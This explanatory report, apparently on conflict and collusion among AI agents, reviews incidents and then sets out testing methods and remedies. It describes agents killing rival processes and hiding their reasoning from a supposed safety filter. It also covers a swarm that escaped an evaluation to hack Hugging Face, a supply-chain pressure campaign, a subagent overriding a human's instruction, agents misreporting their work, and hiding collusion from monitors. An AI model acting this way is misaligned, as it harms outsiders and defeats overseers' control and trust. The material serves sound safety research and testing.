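Unlike the migration experiment, this study compares teams with a single agent. For Opus 5, a team in which each agent served one user achieved 30% of the best possible result, while one agent serving every user achieved 64%. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. When agents had no way to send messages, the teams' results fell to 7% for Opus 5 and 2% for Sonnet 5. But much of the problem in large teams was inactivity rather than conflict. In teams of four, 66% of the Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents acted at least once, but in teams of 16 only 10% and 25% did.

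Direct messages didn't always help, either. In a simulated clinic where each agent tried to get one patient an urgent appointment, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases without direct messages and 69.5% with them. The agents without direct messages could still learn what was going on from shared patient notes and a shared calendar.

Adding a leader to the teams with the shared budget improved their results at every team size, even when the leader could only give advice. This is surprising because making one agent the chief executive had made little difference when Claude agents built a game. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* attributes this to the chief executive having no control over the other agents. Advisory leaders had no control either, but they may have succeeded because Paliskara and colleagues had given them an exact goal, to complete the most valuable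 work by the end of the night.

In another environment, which is closer to the dispute over the backend, four agents each try to get a fix into a shared program before a release, but there isn't time for all four. The teams achieved 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, compared with 92% and 93% for a single agent serving everyone. When the agents knew the release manager's order of priority and a leader dropped the last fix, both models reached 97%. Opus 5 agents did about as well when they knew the order of priority but had no leader.

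Telling the agents whose instructions came first might also have prevented the fight over the backend. But in the release experiment, three of the four users could still get what they wanted, and the agents had no reason to think anyone was sabotaging them. It remains to be tested whether agents would accept a priority order when it means giving up their whole task, or after they've already started locking each other out.

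## What has happened outside planned experiments

Experiments can show how a conflict between agents develops once somebody has arranged it. To judge whether such conflicts start by themselves, you need cases in which nobody set out to make agents fight. Only a few such cases are publicly documented, and they are hard to interpret because nobody varied the conditions and most of the facts come from the companies that ran the agents.

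| Case | Setting | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 agents in one directory | Anthropic's internal traffic, either work or an evaluation | Only the agents' own work, as far as Anthropic reports |
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Evaluation | Hugging Face |
| Mythos 5 agents and a software maintainer | Evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute | The maintainer, whom the agents pressured |
| GTG-1002 spying campaign | Customer use, by a hacking group | The group's targets |
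| *Agents of Chaos* | Research deployment | Mainly the agents' owners |

None of these cases involves ordinary customers using agents for ordinary work, although that is the setting most readers will want to know about.

### Maths agents in the same directory

The case closest to what Hobbes described began with a software fault. Anthropic had set Mythos 5 agents to solve maths problems independently, but the program that launched them sometimes started several in the same directory by accident. Those agents then shared files, tools and a rate limit (a cap on how many requests a service will accept in a given time). According to Anthropic, many of them killed the agents they shared these resources with and tried to avoid being killed themselves. Some started new processes under disguised names, some launched what they called "decoy" processes, and some wrote background scripts that killed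 duplicates.

Anthropic found this by monitoring its internal traffic. It doesn't say whether the agents were doing everyday work or being evaluated, though a batch of maths problems looks more like an evaluation. It mentions no damage beyond the agents' own work.

The experiment with three target languages didn't show whether agents would fight if their tasks were compatible. This case helps answer that question, because the maths agents attacked each other even though one agent solving its problem wouldn't have prevented the others from solving theirs.

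The agents did have something to compete for. In a made-up example, four agents share a limit of 60 requests per minute, so each gets 15. An agent that kills one of the others can expect 20, and an agent that kills all three gets 60. But Anthropic doesn't report any agent reasoning like this, and the scripts for killing duplicates suggest that the killing began more innocently. An agent that finds a second copy of its own program running may take it for a leftover from an earlier attempt. Killing a leftover process is routine cleanup, and under the test of intention described earlier, it wouldn't be an attack on another agent, even if another agent was in fact running the process.

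The agents were also wrong about why their own processes kept dying. Other agents were the cause, but some concluded that a safety filter was scanning their written reasoning for certain keywords and killing the processes of any agent that used them. They adopted a "disguised vocabulary" so that the filter wouldn't detect what they were thinking about, which did nothing to stop the other agents.

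The theory had some basis. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that sort text or commands into allowed and forbidden, to block some of what its agents try to do, so an agent that has met one before has some reason to suspect one again. But an agent could easily have checked the theory by starting a harmless process without writing any suspicious words and seeing whether it kept running.

Changing several things at once would have made the real cause harder to find. Suppose an agent renames its process and changes its vocabulary at the same time, and the process survives. The new name may have hidden it from a rival's script, but the agent could just as easily credit the new vocabulary. It would then be more confident in a false explanation and still not know that other agents were present.

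Because the agent mistakenly blamed a filter, its coded language shows that it would hide its reasoning from what it took to be a safety control. An operator might reasonably consider this worse than diffidence towards other agents, which the coded language doesn't show. Hobbes's frightened man knows that he is afraid of his neighbour, but an agent that blames a filter isn't defending itself against a rival. Anthropic says its monitoring found no long-term strategic evasion of oversight, and this episode looks more like improvisation than a plan.

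The case partly meets the four conditions for Hobbesian dynamics. Nobody instructed the harm, agents killed other agents, and many of the targets defended themselves. However, it isn't clear how many of the attackers knew that their targets were agents, and Anthropic doesn't say how long the fighting lasted or whether any of the agents tried to stop it. The best explanation is a software fault that grew into a conflict. The fault put the agents in the same directory, shared limits on requests gave them a reason to interfere with each other, and their false beliefs kept them from resolving the problem. Giving each agent its own directory and its own allowance of requests would probably have prevented the conflict.

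### How the company's risk assessment treats such cases

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment in the company's models is low. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi, quotes its definition of misalignment as covering any computation that could influence what the model does and that a reasonable person with full understanding would consider unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with Claude's constitution. The definition excludes honest mistakes.

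By this definition, some of the maths agents' actions were misaligned and others were not, and the same log can contain both kinds a few lines apart. Killing a process that an agent sincerely believed was a leftover would be an honest mistake. Using coded language to get past a supposed safety filter would probably count as misalignment, even though the filter had nothing to do with the problem.

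Anthropic assesses eight ways misaligned models could contribute to a catastrophe. They include undermining safety research, poisoning the training data of later models and copying themselves out of the company's control. None of the eight is a fight between agents. Zvi objects that the assessment concentrates on intended harm and leaves out harm a model does incidentally while pursuing something else. A fight over a directory is mostly incidental harm.

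Anthropic raised its overall rating of alignment risk from "very low" in June to "low" in August. According to Zvi, the specific arguments still supported "very low", but Anthropic chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. The change therefore isn't a sign that fights between agents had become more common or more serious.

### OpenAI agents that joined forces

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation did almost the opposite of what the maths agents had done. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other, but METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined an attack in which agents got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

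According to Anderson, who draws on a talk OpenAI researchers gave in August, the agents improvised the board by leaving messages for each other in the names of files on an internal server for software packages. They started to call themselves a "swarm". One wrote in its reasoning that it should carry on because of "peers doing it", and others used attack methods their peers had posted. OpenAI once cleared the board without realizing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again.

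In this serious incident, the victim was a company and the agents helped each other, so it wasn't a war of all against all. The agents ran code that strangers had posted, but in Hobbes's state of nature nobody can rely on a stranger. If these agents had been that suspicious of each other, the board would have been useless to them.

Hobbes allows for alliances in the state of nature, but people form them out of fear, and Hugging Face hadn't threatened the agents. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be attacking mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them. Anderson describes the aim slightly differently, as getting the answers. In both accounts, the agents were pursuing a better result on their task, and collusion against an outsider is the best explanation.

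What each agent stood to gain from the others may explain much of the contrast with the maths agents. When agents share a rate limit, every request that one of them sends leaves less for the rest. A method of breaking into a system doesn't run out when somebody copies it. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of finding a way past some obstacle by itself. If 100 agents search independently and share whatever they find, the chance that all of them get past it is

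1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

The agent that finds the method loses nothing by posting it, as long as nobody ranks the agents against each other. The numbers are again invented, but the same agent, with the same disposition, could have good reason to share in one of these situations and to fight in the other.

The maths agents shared a directory, so any of them could have left a message in a file, much as OpenAI's agents did. The lack of a way to communicate therefore doesn't explain why they fought. However, some of them apparently didn't realise that other agents were causing their trouble. The two groups also came from different companies, had different training and were doing different work, so nobody can say which of these differences mattered most.

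### Why the agents went along with each other

Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks the way it trains agents to work in teams played an important role in making them defer to one another. In this training, one agent acts as an orchestrator and directs others as its subagents. A subagent presumably learns that a message from another agent is usually an instruction to follow. If it then finds a message board full of other agents' plans, it may treat those as instructions too.

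The same training could explain self-sacrifice, in which an agent gives up its own task, or its own chance of a good score, to help the group. A subagent's own part matters only as a contribution to the success of the whole job. Anderson considers it an important open question how readily agents will abandon their own task for one a group assigns them.

A single case at Anthropic is a small sign of the same habit of giving another agent's word more weight than a human's. In this case, which Anthropic's monitor found, a human had told a supervisor agent and its subagent not to edit a running job, and both acknowledged this in writing. The subagent then edited the job anyway and cited an instruction from its supervisor as approval.

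Another possible cause is imitation. An agent that reads about its peers' attack may infer that attacking is normal in this environment or that somebody has permitted it. This would be an example of bad ideas spreading between agents, which Anderson warns about, and it could happen even if none of the agents had a lasting hostile goal beforehand.

Or the agents on the board may have needed little persuading. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to discover the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. This could also explain why there is no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop the swarm. The 700 attackers are about 58% of the 1,200 agents that used the board, but they could be a much smaller share of all the agents in the evaluation. If 10,000 agents had taken part, for example, the attackers would be 7%.

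Finally, the agents may have learned from their training on difficult tasks that working together gets results. Anderson would find this more worrying than an effect of subagent training, because a company could change one kind of training more easily than a strategy that agents learn from many kinds of training. Comparing models from developers with different training methods could help distinguish the two explanations, but how much subagent training each company does isn't public.

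For this evaluation, OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring and was using models that refused fewer requests for help with hacking. In practice, the agents therefore had no common power over them. The outsider suffered as a result, but the agents still behaved peacefully towards each other.

Developers who train the deference away might get conflict in its place. Anderson describes the risks of each training option. Agents trained to cooperate fully may be too ready to join a group that has gone wrong. Agents rewarded for their own contributions to a shared task have a reason to claim credit falsely, leave work to others and hide what they are doing from their teammates. Agents trained to compete may exploit each other, as they did in Vending-Bench Arena. An agent that is hard for a swarm to recruit may also be harder for a human to redirect. These are mostly predictions. Of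 these settings, only the Arena has much evidence behind it.

Anderson also expects accounts of the swarm to end up in future models' training data, where they could make swarms slightly more likely. Experiments by Tice and his colleagues give some support to his expectation of a small effect, since extra stories about badly behaved AI made their models only a little worse. If models do imitate this story, they will learn to collude, because it contains hardly any fighting between agents.

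### Cooperation between separate test runs

The UK AI Security Institute found another case of cooperation that nobody had asked for. In a cybersecurity evaluation, Mythos 5 tried to carry out a real supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people will install. It pressured the maintainer of an open-source project, who decides which changes go in. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the model was running without its safeguards and had deliberately been given internet access.

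According to Anderson's account of the institute's findings, copies of Mythos 5 in different runs of the evaluation coordinated with each other through public code repositories. They also used accounts that other agents had created on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The person harmed was again an outsider, and the behavior again fits collusion better than hostility. Anderson considers this case less serious than OpenAI's case.

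Some of this may not have been cooperation. An agent that finds a working account and uses it isn't necessarily helping anyone, and the agent that created the account may not have meant to leave it for others. A message addressed to later runs would be much better evidence that an agent meant to coordinate.

Either way, contact between runs is a problem for anyone who wants to draw conclusions from them. Testers usually treat separate runs as independent. If the results of *n* runs have an average correlation of ρ with each other, they are worth only about

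n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent runs when a tester estimates an average. With 100 runs and a correlation of just 0.05, that comes to about 17. The ten peaceful runs in the earlier example would also have been weaker evidence if the agents had been leaving each other notes.

Anthropic says that each incident in its own evaluations involved a single copy of Claude that made no attempt to coordinate with others. Those agents harmed outsiders, but the incidents provide no evidence about how agents treat each other.

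The GTG-1002 campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, is the only case of customer use. A hacking group used Claude for spying and had it divide the work into harmless-looking pieces and give them to other Claude agents. Each agent saw too little of the plan to recognise what it was helping with, and Anthropic's monitoring missed the overall plan for the same reason. The campaign is no evidence that agents are hostile to each other, because the hostile intent came from the hackers and the agents cooperated as part of their assigned work.

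### A laboratory deployment and a social network

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Sap and colleagues, describes a study that falls between an experiment and real use. Twenty researchers interacted with six agents for two weeks. Some made ordinary requests, and others tried to make the agents fail.

In one case, a researcher who didn't own an agent persuaded it to adopt a written "constitution", stored in a document that the researcher could edit. The researcher later added rules to the document, and the agent followed them, including by trying to get other agents to shut down. The case fails the condition that nobody instructed the harm, because a person planted the instruction, even though the log would look like one agent attacking others. It also adds a route to conflict that requires neither a hostile disposition nor a dispute over resources, since an outsider who can write to something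 an agent trusts can turn that agent against others.

Also during the deployment, one agent noticed that somebody was making the same suspicious request to it and to another agent. It warned the other agent, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy towards such requests. Nobody had told them to look out for each other. This is evidence against the idea that agents are naturally suspicious of their peers, though it is also another case of agents banding together, this time for a good purpose.

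Both cases provide little evidence of how often such incidents occur, because the researchers were looking for failures and the six agents formed only 15 possible pairs. The study is better evidence of what can happen when agents have memory, email and a command line than of what usually happens.

Social networks for agents offer many more encounters but weaker evidence. On Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, AI agents post and comment while people watch. The agents' owners can tell them what to write, and people have also posted while pretending to be agents. So when one account threatens another, it's often impossible to tell whether an agent chose to make the threat. Even if one did, the threat would be only hostile words, the weakest kind of observation in the order set out earlier.

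An agent on a forum usually can't end another agent's processes. It could still do damage if other agents followed instructions in its posts, much as OpenAI's agents used methods they found on their board. An investigator would then need the posts and the logs of the agents that read them, to see which commands those agents ran and whether the instruction came from an agent or a person.

### Which cases become public

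All these cases became public because somebody found them striking. Nobody publishes a report when two agents edit the same folder for an hour without incident, and it seems nobody counts such meetings. Without that count, nobody can calculate from the published cases how often agents fight. Five fights would be one in 20,000 meetings if agents had met 100,000 times, but one in 20 million if they had met 100 million times.

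Investigators can sometimes compare the number of incidents with the number of opportunities for one. Zvi writes that Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during evaluations, and that three real websites were hacked as a result. That is about one hack per 47,000 instances of access. But he adds that Anthropic noticed none of this until it did a large review prompted by the events at OpenAI. Before the review, a reader relying on the company's published incidents would have counted no hacks.

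Anthropic later found a fourth attack. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that it took place in January 2026, eight months before the company disclosed it. An early version of Opus 4.6 was doing a hacking exercise and accidentally broke the system it was supposed to attack. It tried eight times to quit but had no way to, and then attacked an unrelated organisation's machine. Only 1% of the blocks of reasoning it wrote considered the possibility that the machine belonged to someone else. Like the maths agents, it acted on a mistaken belief about where it was, but this case took much longer to come to light.

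The type of harm also affects whether anyone reports it. An outsider attacked by agents has good reason to investigate and complain. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. When agents attack each other inside a company, they waste some computing time and spoil some work, and an engineer may restart the job without asking why it failed. The public record may therefore overrepresent collusion relative to fighting. Most known cases are collusion, but that is weak evidence that agents cooperate more often than they fight.

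Cybersecurity evaluations are over-represented too. Anthropic notes that they select for persistence and that developers run them many thousands of times. Developers also often switch off the safeguards to measure what a model can do. A behaviour that occurs once in 50,000 runs will probably turn up in these evaluations, and the developer will probably investigate it. An accounting firm that runs a few agents may never see the same behaviour, or may not recognise it.

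You also can't compare companies by the number of incidents they publish, because a company that monitors or discloses less will seem to have more peaceful agents. Two of the five cases in the table come from Anthropic's own disclosures. Zvi credits the company for revealing alarming things that it didn't have to, but his favourable view depends on assuming that it isn't leaving out the worst.

The share of agent traffic that companies monitor changes over time. Anthropic says it has extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its most capable agents. A company that goes from monitoring a quarter of its traffic to monitoring all of it should expect to find about four times as many fights, even if its agents behave the same way. Anyone comparing its incidents from one year to the next needs to know what share of traffic it monitored in each.

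## Testing a system of agents

Nobody counts the occasions when agents meet peacefully, so a company can't look up how often agents like its own will fight and has to test them together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), recommends assembling the agents as they will run in practice, inside a closed-off environment, and letting them interact over many rounds. It suggests starting with few agents and few permitted actions, and adding more as trust in the controls grows.

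### Listing where the agents meet

A tester should begin by listing everything that more than one agent can change, and what each agent could do to the others through it. The list should cover files and machine time, but also budgets, calendars and approval rules, which are easy to miss. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes an invented retailer with one agent that keeps products in stock and another that limits the money tied up in unsold goods. The stock agent orders more, so the cash agent delays the orders. The stock agent then marks every order as critical, the cash agent requires the finance chief's approval for anything over $10,000, and the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Each agent keeps countering the other's last move without attacking its processes, and the company loses its bulk discounts.

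The tester also needs to know how the system handles clashing requests. If it carries out requests in the order they arrive, that order can decide which agent gets a resource, even when the agents' intentions stay the same. Rejecting every clashing request removes this effect but may prevent useful work, as *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (2026) points out. A test that settles clashes differently from the live system could therefore show conflict that wouldn't occur in the live system, or miss conflict that would.

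### Choosing outcomes before the first run

Next, the tester should write down which outcomes to count. These should include how each episode ends, any lockouts during it, whether an agent tried to make contact before taking forceful action, and how many users got what they asked for.

Lost access is easy to measure in agent-minutes. Three agents in a four-hour episode have 720 agent-minutes. If one agent locks the other two out for half an hour and then agrees to a truce, the group loses 60 agent-minutes, or about 8%. The same episode would count as a complete success if the measure were the truce rate.

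Choosing the comparisons in advance matters too. A tester with eight versions of an experiment can compare 28 pairs. At the usual 5% threshold, about 1.4 of them will look significant on average even if none of the versions differ. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for this across every pair, including any the analyst might prefer to leave out of the report.

### What an agent does without a rival

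An agent that ends another agent's job may treat any obstacle the same way, so the tester should first run each model without other agents. The best published baseline of this kind is *ClashBench*, by Xie, Li and colleagues (2026). In each of its 268 cases, a job is already using a resource, such as a graphics card, a locked file or a meeting room, when an agent receives a task that needs the same one. To avoid mistaking a broken task for a conflict, they used a case only after checking that the new task succeeded when the resource was free, ran into trouble while the first job held it, and succeeded again after the job released it.

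In 44.5% of runs across 17 models, the agents completed their own task but left the existing job broken. One agent needed a room for a client meeting, so it cancelled a team's recurring meeting and reported only that it had booked the room. Even the lowest rate, for Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, was 25.2%.

No other agent fought back in these cases. If a tester puts two agents together and one destroys the other's job in 40% of runs, the second agent's presence may have made no difference. Only an increase over the rate without a second agent, or tactics such as disguises, would point to hostility.

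Testers should also run the agent alone for as long as it would run in a group. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, gave copies of a model private briefs about how to divide a budget, and had them answer a personality questionnaire before and after 30 rounds of conversation. The copies that talked changed their answers more than copies that only read the briefs. But copies that spent the 30 rounds writing alone showed about three quarters of that extra change, and the remaining difference could easily be chance. Without this control, the researchers might have attributed all of the extra change to conversation. The study measured questionnaire answers rather than hostility, but an agent that has worked for four hours may also act differently from a fresh one, whether or not it has met other agents.

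### Three conditions in eight combinations

Once the baselines are in place, the tester can vary conditions that should matter if Hobbes's argument is right, such as whether the agents' tasks are compatible, whether the agents know about each other at the start, and whether there is an arbiter. These three conditions give eight combinations. With 120 episodes of each, as many as Anthropic ran per model, the total is 960. If each episode has three agents and lasts four hours, the test takes 11,520 agent-hours.

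Every combination has a partner that differs from it in only one condition, so the tester can still see the effect of changing one thing at a time. The tester can also use each episode in all three comparisons and see whether the effect of one condition depends on another. For example, an arbiter might help only when the agents know that the trouble comes from other agents, because otherwise they have no dispute to bring to it.

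How many episodes a comparison needs depends on the size of the effect. Suppose agents settle 60% of conflicts by force without an arbiter, and the tester wants to detect a fall to 40%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of episodes needed on each side is then

n = [1.96√(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

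where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and m is their average. With 0.6 and 0.4, this comes to about 97, so 120 episodes per combination are enough. Smaller effects need more episodes. The last column below assumes rates near 50%, where differences are hardest to detect.

| Effect to measure | Episodes on each side | Smallest difference the test would reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatible tasks, averaged over everything else | 480 | 9 percentage points |
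| An arbiter, when tasks are incompatible | 240 | 13 percentage points |
| An arbiter, when tasks are incompatible and agents don't know of each other | 120 | 18 percentage points |

An arbiter may have nothing to do when the agents' tasks are compatible, so including those episodes in the average would make its effect look smaller. If half the episodes had compatible tasks and none of those ended in a forceful settlement, a fall from 60% to 40% in the other half would appear as a fall from 30% to 20% overall. The compatible episodes are still worth running because they show whether sharing an environment is enough to start a fight.

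### What a peaceful result proves

If the agents never attack each other in 120 independent episodes, the true attack rate could still be above zero. At a rate of *p* per episode, the chance of seeing no attacks is (1 − *p*)^120, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 2.5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 2.5%. When no attacks occur, dividing 3 by the number of episodes gives approximately this upper limit.

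The shortcut fails if the observations aren't independent. A tester might report that none of 120 agents attacked, when in fact they worked in 40 groups of three. Agents in a group share a history, so if one stays calm the others probably will too. The earlier correction for correlated test runs also works within each group of three. With a correlation of 0.8, the 120 agents are worth

120 / (1 + 0.8 × 2) ≈ 46

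independent observations, and the upper limit rises to about 6.5%. Zheng and colleagues recommend a stricter rule, which treats each interacting group as one observation. That leaves 40, and a limit of about 7.5%.

Even the lower limit would allow many fights in a large system. If agents fight in one meeting out of 10,000, a test of 120 episodes will miss it about 99% of the time. At that rate, a company whose agents meet a million times a day would have about 100 fights a day. The tester would need roughly 30,000 episodes without a fight to rule out a rate that high.

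Testers may be able to estimate rare behaviour from fewer tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each of many prompts was to produce a harmful response. The highest of these probabilities grew predictably as they added prompts, which let them forecast behaviour across up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. A tester could do the same with starting situations for groups of agents. The forecasts might not be as good, since a fight depends on a long exchange as well as on how it starts.

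### Reading the logs

Testers have to compare what agents did with what they reported. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent called Ash agreed to delete an email containing a secret. It had no tool for this, so it wiped its own mail program and said the secret was gone. Its owner found the email still on the mail provider's server. When Xie and colleagues checked runs in which an agent had deliberately displaced another job, 31.9% of the final reports mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it.

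In 65.6% of the runs where an agent told the user about the conflict, it interfered before the user had decided anything. Agents explicitly recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 64.7% of runs, and they interfered more often in those runs than in the rest, so most of the interference wasn't due to a failure to notice the conflict.

Reading thousands of logs usually requires an AI grader, which may be biased. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), all four graders favoured their own model family most when they scored how agents handled complaints. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that removing the models' names eliminated only about 8% of this bias in grades for medical answers. The bias doesn't always change the conclusions. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, comparisons between models stayed stable under most choices of grader, though not when Gemini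 3.1 Pro graded alone.

The safest approach is to use an ordinary program for whatever it can check, such as whether an agent lost access. The 44.5% figure comes from such programs. To judge intent, Xie and his colleagues used Qwen3.8-27B, which was also one of the models they tested. They checked 50 of its judgements by hand and agreed with 98% of them. Using graders from two model families is better than using graders from one, but the two aren't fully independent. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

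### When the agents recognise the test

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) confirms that leading models often recognise a test, but researchers disagree about how much this affects the models' behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' remarks about being tested make little difference to their behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites Schoen and colleagues, who changed how often models acted covertly by adding or removing such remarks in their reasoning. It also cites evidence that training on information about tests can make a model safer even if it never mentions being tested. Testers therefore can't rule out this effect by searching the logs for such remarks.

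*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model because the model so often mentioned being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) develops a less drastic option, which is to restrict the claim. For example, an evaluator can defend the claim that the agents didn't fight in 120 test episodes, but not that they don't fight in general.

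A dramatic prompt can exaggerate hostility by inviting agents to act out a conflict. It may also help agents recognise the test, because few real work tickets mention rivals or survival. Testers can reduce both problems by reusing the operator's prompts, file names and past jobs, and introducing the conflict only through the tasks.

### Mixed groups, then live use

A result from three copies of one model may not hold for a mixed group. With two models and three agents, the tester can run all four combinations, from three copies of one model to three copies of the other. If one model starts most of the fights in every group that includes it, its disposition probably matters. If fights are common only in the mixed groups, the models may be misinterpreting each other's messages.

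The software that connects a model to its tools, called a harness, can also change the result. When the same models were tested on the same *ClashBench* cases with two harnesses, 17.9% of the comparisons showed interference with one harness but not the other, although the average interference rates differed by only 1.5 percentage points. In one case, the agent in Claude Code refused to end the existing job without permission, but in the OpenCode harness it ended the job. Most cases were run only once per setting, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. Still, a company that changes its harness should repeat at least part of the test.

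No test covers everything, so the operator has to keep watching after launch. Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running copy of an agent its own identity in the logs, so that people can tell which of several identical agents took an action. The people watching need the authority to stop an agent, and stopping it should also stop any agents it has launched. Reid and colleagues also suggest adding known failures to the reviewers' queue to see how many they catch. The operator should count ordinary encounters between agents as well as hostile ones, so that it can calculate how often encounters turn hostile.

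### Remedies for competition

If agents fight because they need the same thing, the simplest remedy is to give each its own. *CoAgent* (2026) describes the usual ways to do this for shared files: run one agent at a time, divide the files between the agents, or give each agent a copy and merge the copies at the end. Locking a file while an agent uses it works badly because an agent may work for hours and block the others. Dividing the files "reduces but does not eliminate conflicts", according to *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), because agents may still need files outside their share.

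Separating agents may reduce performance only slightly when the work divides easily. Anthropic had a group of 45 agents search software for security flaws while sharing a forum, and compared them with agents that each searched an assigned part alone. In the core code where the lone agents had to look, both sets of agents found about the same number of flaws for the same amount of computation. But most of the flaws were different, with only 12 found by both, so the lone agents weren't a full substitute for the group.

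Separate copies also just postpone a dispute like the one over the programming language, because somebody still has to choose which version goes live. Quotas would suit the other common case, where agents compete for a shared allowance. Xie and colleagues recommend quotas and isolation but tested only instructions. Asking agents to avoid affecting existing work made them displace other jobs less often, but they still did so in 38.2% of runs.

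### Remedies for mistrust

An agent that finds its work reversed needs to know who reversed it and on whose orders. The operator can attach this information to every change, tell agents at the start who else is working in the system, and give them a channel for questions. Nobody has tested these measures together on agents with incompatible tasks, so the main argument for them is based on how the agents' mistakes arise.

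In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace, an unlabelled file misled a group of agents. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When a Claude agent was asked to look it up, it created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list over four days, although humans repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Reid and colleagues think that a record of who created the file, and from what, would have helped. An agent could learn from a similar record that a suspected saboteur is a colleague with different instructions.

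However, the identities have to be hard to fake. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents were vulnerable to people impersonating an owner. A false label could cause a fight if an agent trusts it.

### Remedies for the missing common power

An arbiter can take several forms. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026) sets out three ways to settle disputes: direct negotiation, a mediator and a fixed procedure. In *CoopEval* (2026), agents propose mediators and vote on them, and everyone knows beforehand what the chosen mediator would do in each situation. When users' instructions conflict, though, an operator would probably want a human to decide, or at least to set the order of priority.

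The arbiter also has to be available. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studied pairs of agents that had to ask a reviewer for changes to each other's files. When the reviewer stopped responding, the agent that owned a file often made the change without review, as a favour to the other. This happened at least once in 58.8% of the task series. The agents were being helpful, but when the obvious change would break something for an absent team, 43.7% of the completed favours broke it.

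A rule against editing anything outside one's own task eliminated these favours in the model tested. The rule seems to have worked much better than the polite request in *ClashBench*, but the agents also had less reason to disobey it. An agent can refuse a favour and still finish its own work, but it may fail its task if it leaves an existing job alone. Instructions are therefore most likely to fail when agents are competing. An agent without administrator rights can't lock anyone out, however it interprets its instructions, so the operator should limit permissions in those cases instead.

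### Channels that prevent fights and enable collusion

Letting agents communicate can remedy mistrust, but it also makes collusion easier. In one of Choudhury's tests, agents did unreviewed favours on 86% of tasks when they shared a channel and on 20% when they didn't, because without the channel an agent couldn't see its peer's requests to the reviewer and so didn't volunteer to help. OpenAI's agents used their improvised message board to attack an outsider. But removing every channel would make it harder for agents to settle misunderstandings.

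One compromise is to keep the channel and monitor it. *Colosseum* (2026) tested this by telling some agents to collude through a private channel and having a monitor post reports of any plotting to a public board. The colluders' advantage fell from 3.8 points to 0.4, but with only 40 paired runs, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 6.1 points. Agents that collude without instructions may also be harder to catch, and Anderson warns that if collusion earns high rewards in training, models will be pushed to hide it from the monitor.

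Another compromise is to allow help but show agents its consequences. When Choudhury and colleagues told agents exactly which earlier edits had broken another team's work, the share of favours that did harm fell from 43.9% to 20.7%, while agents helped each other as often as before. An operator deciding how much communication to allow could add the communication channel to the experiment as a fourth condition, which would double the combinations to 16. The experiment should then also measure harm to customers and other outsiders, because a channel that ends the fighting by helping agents collude would otherwise look like a success.
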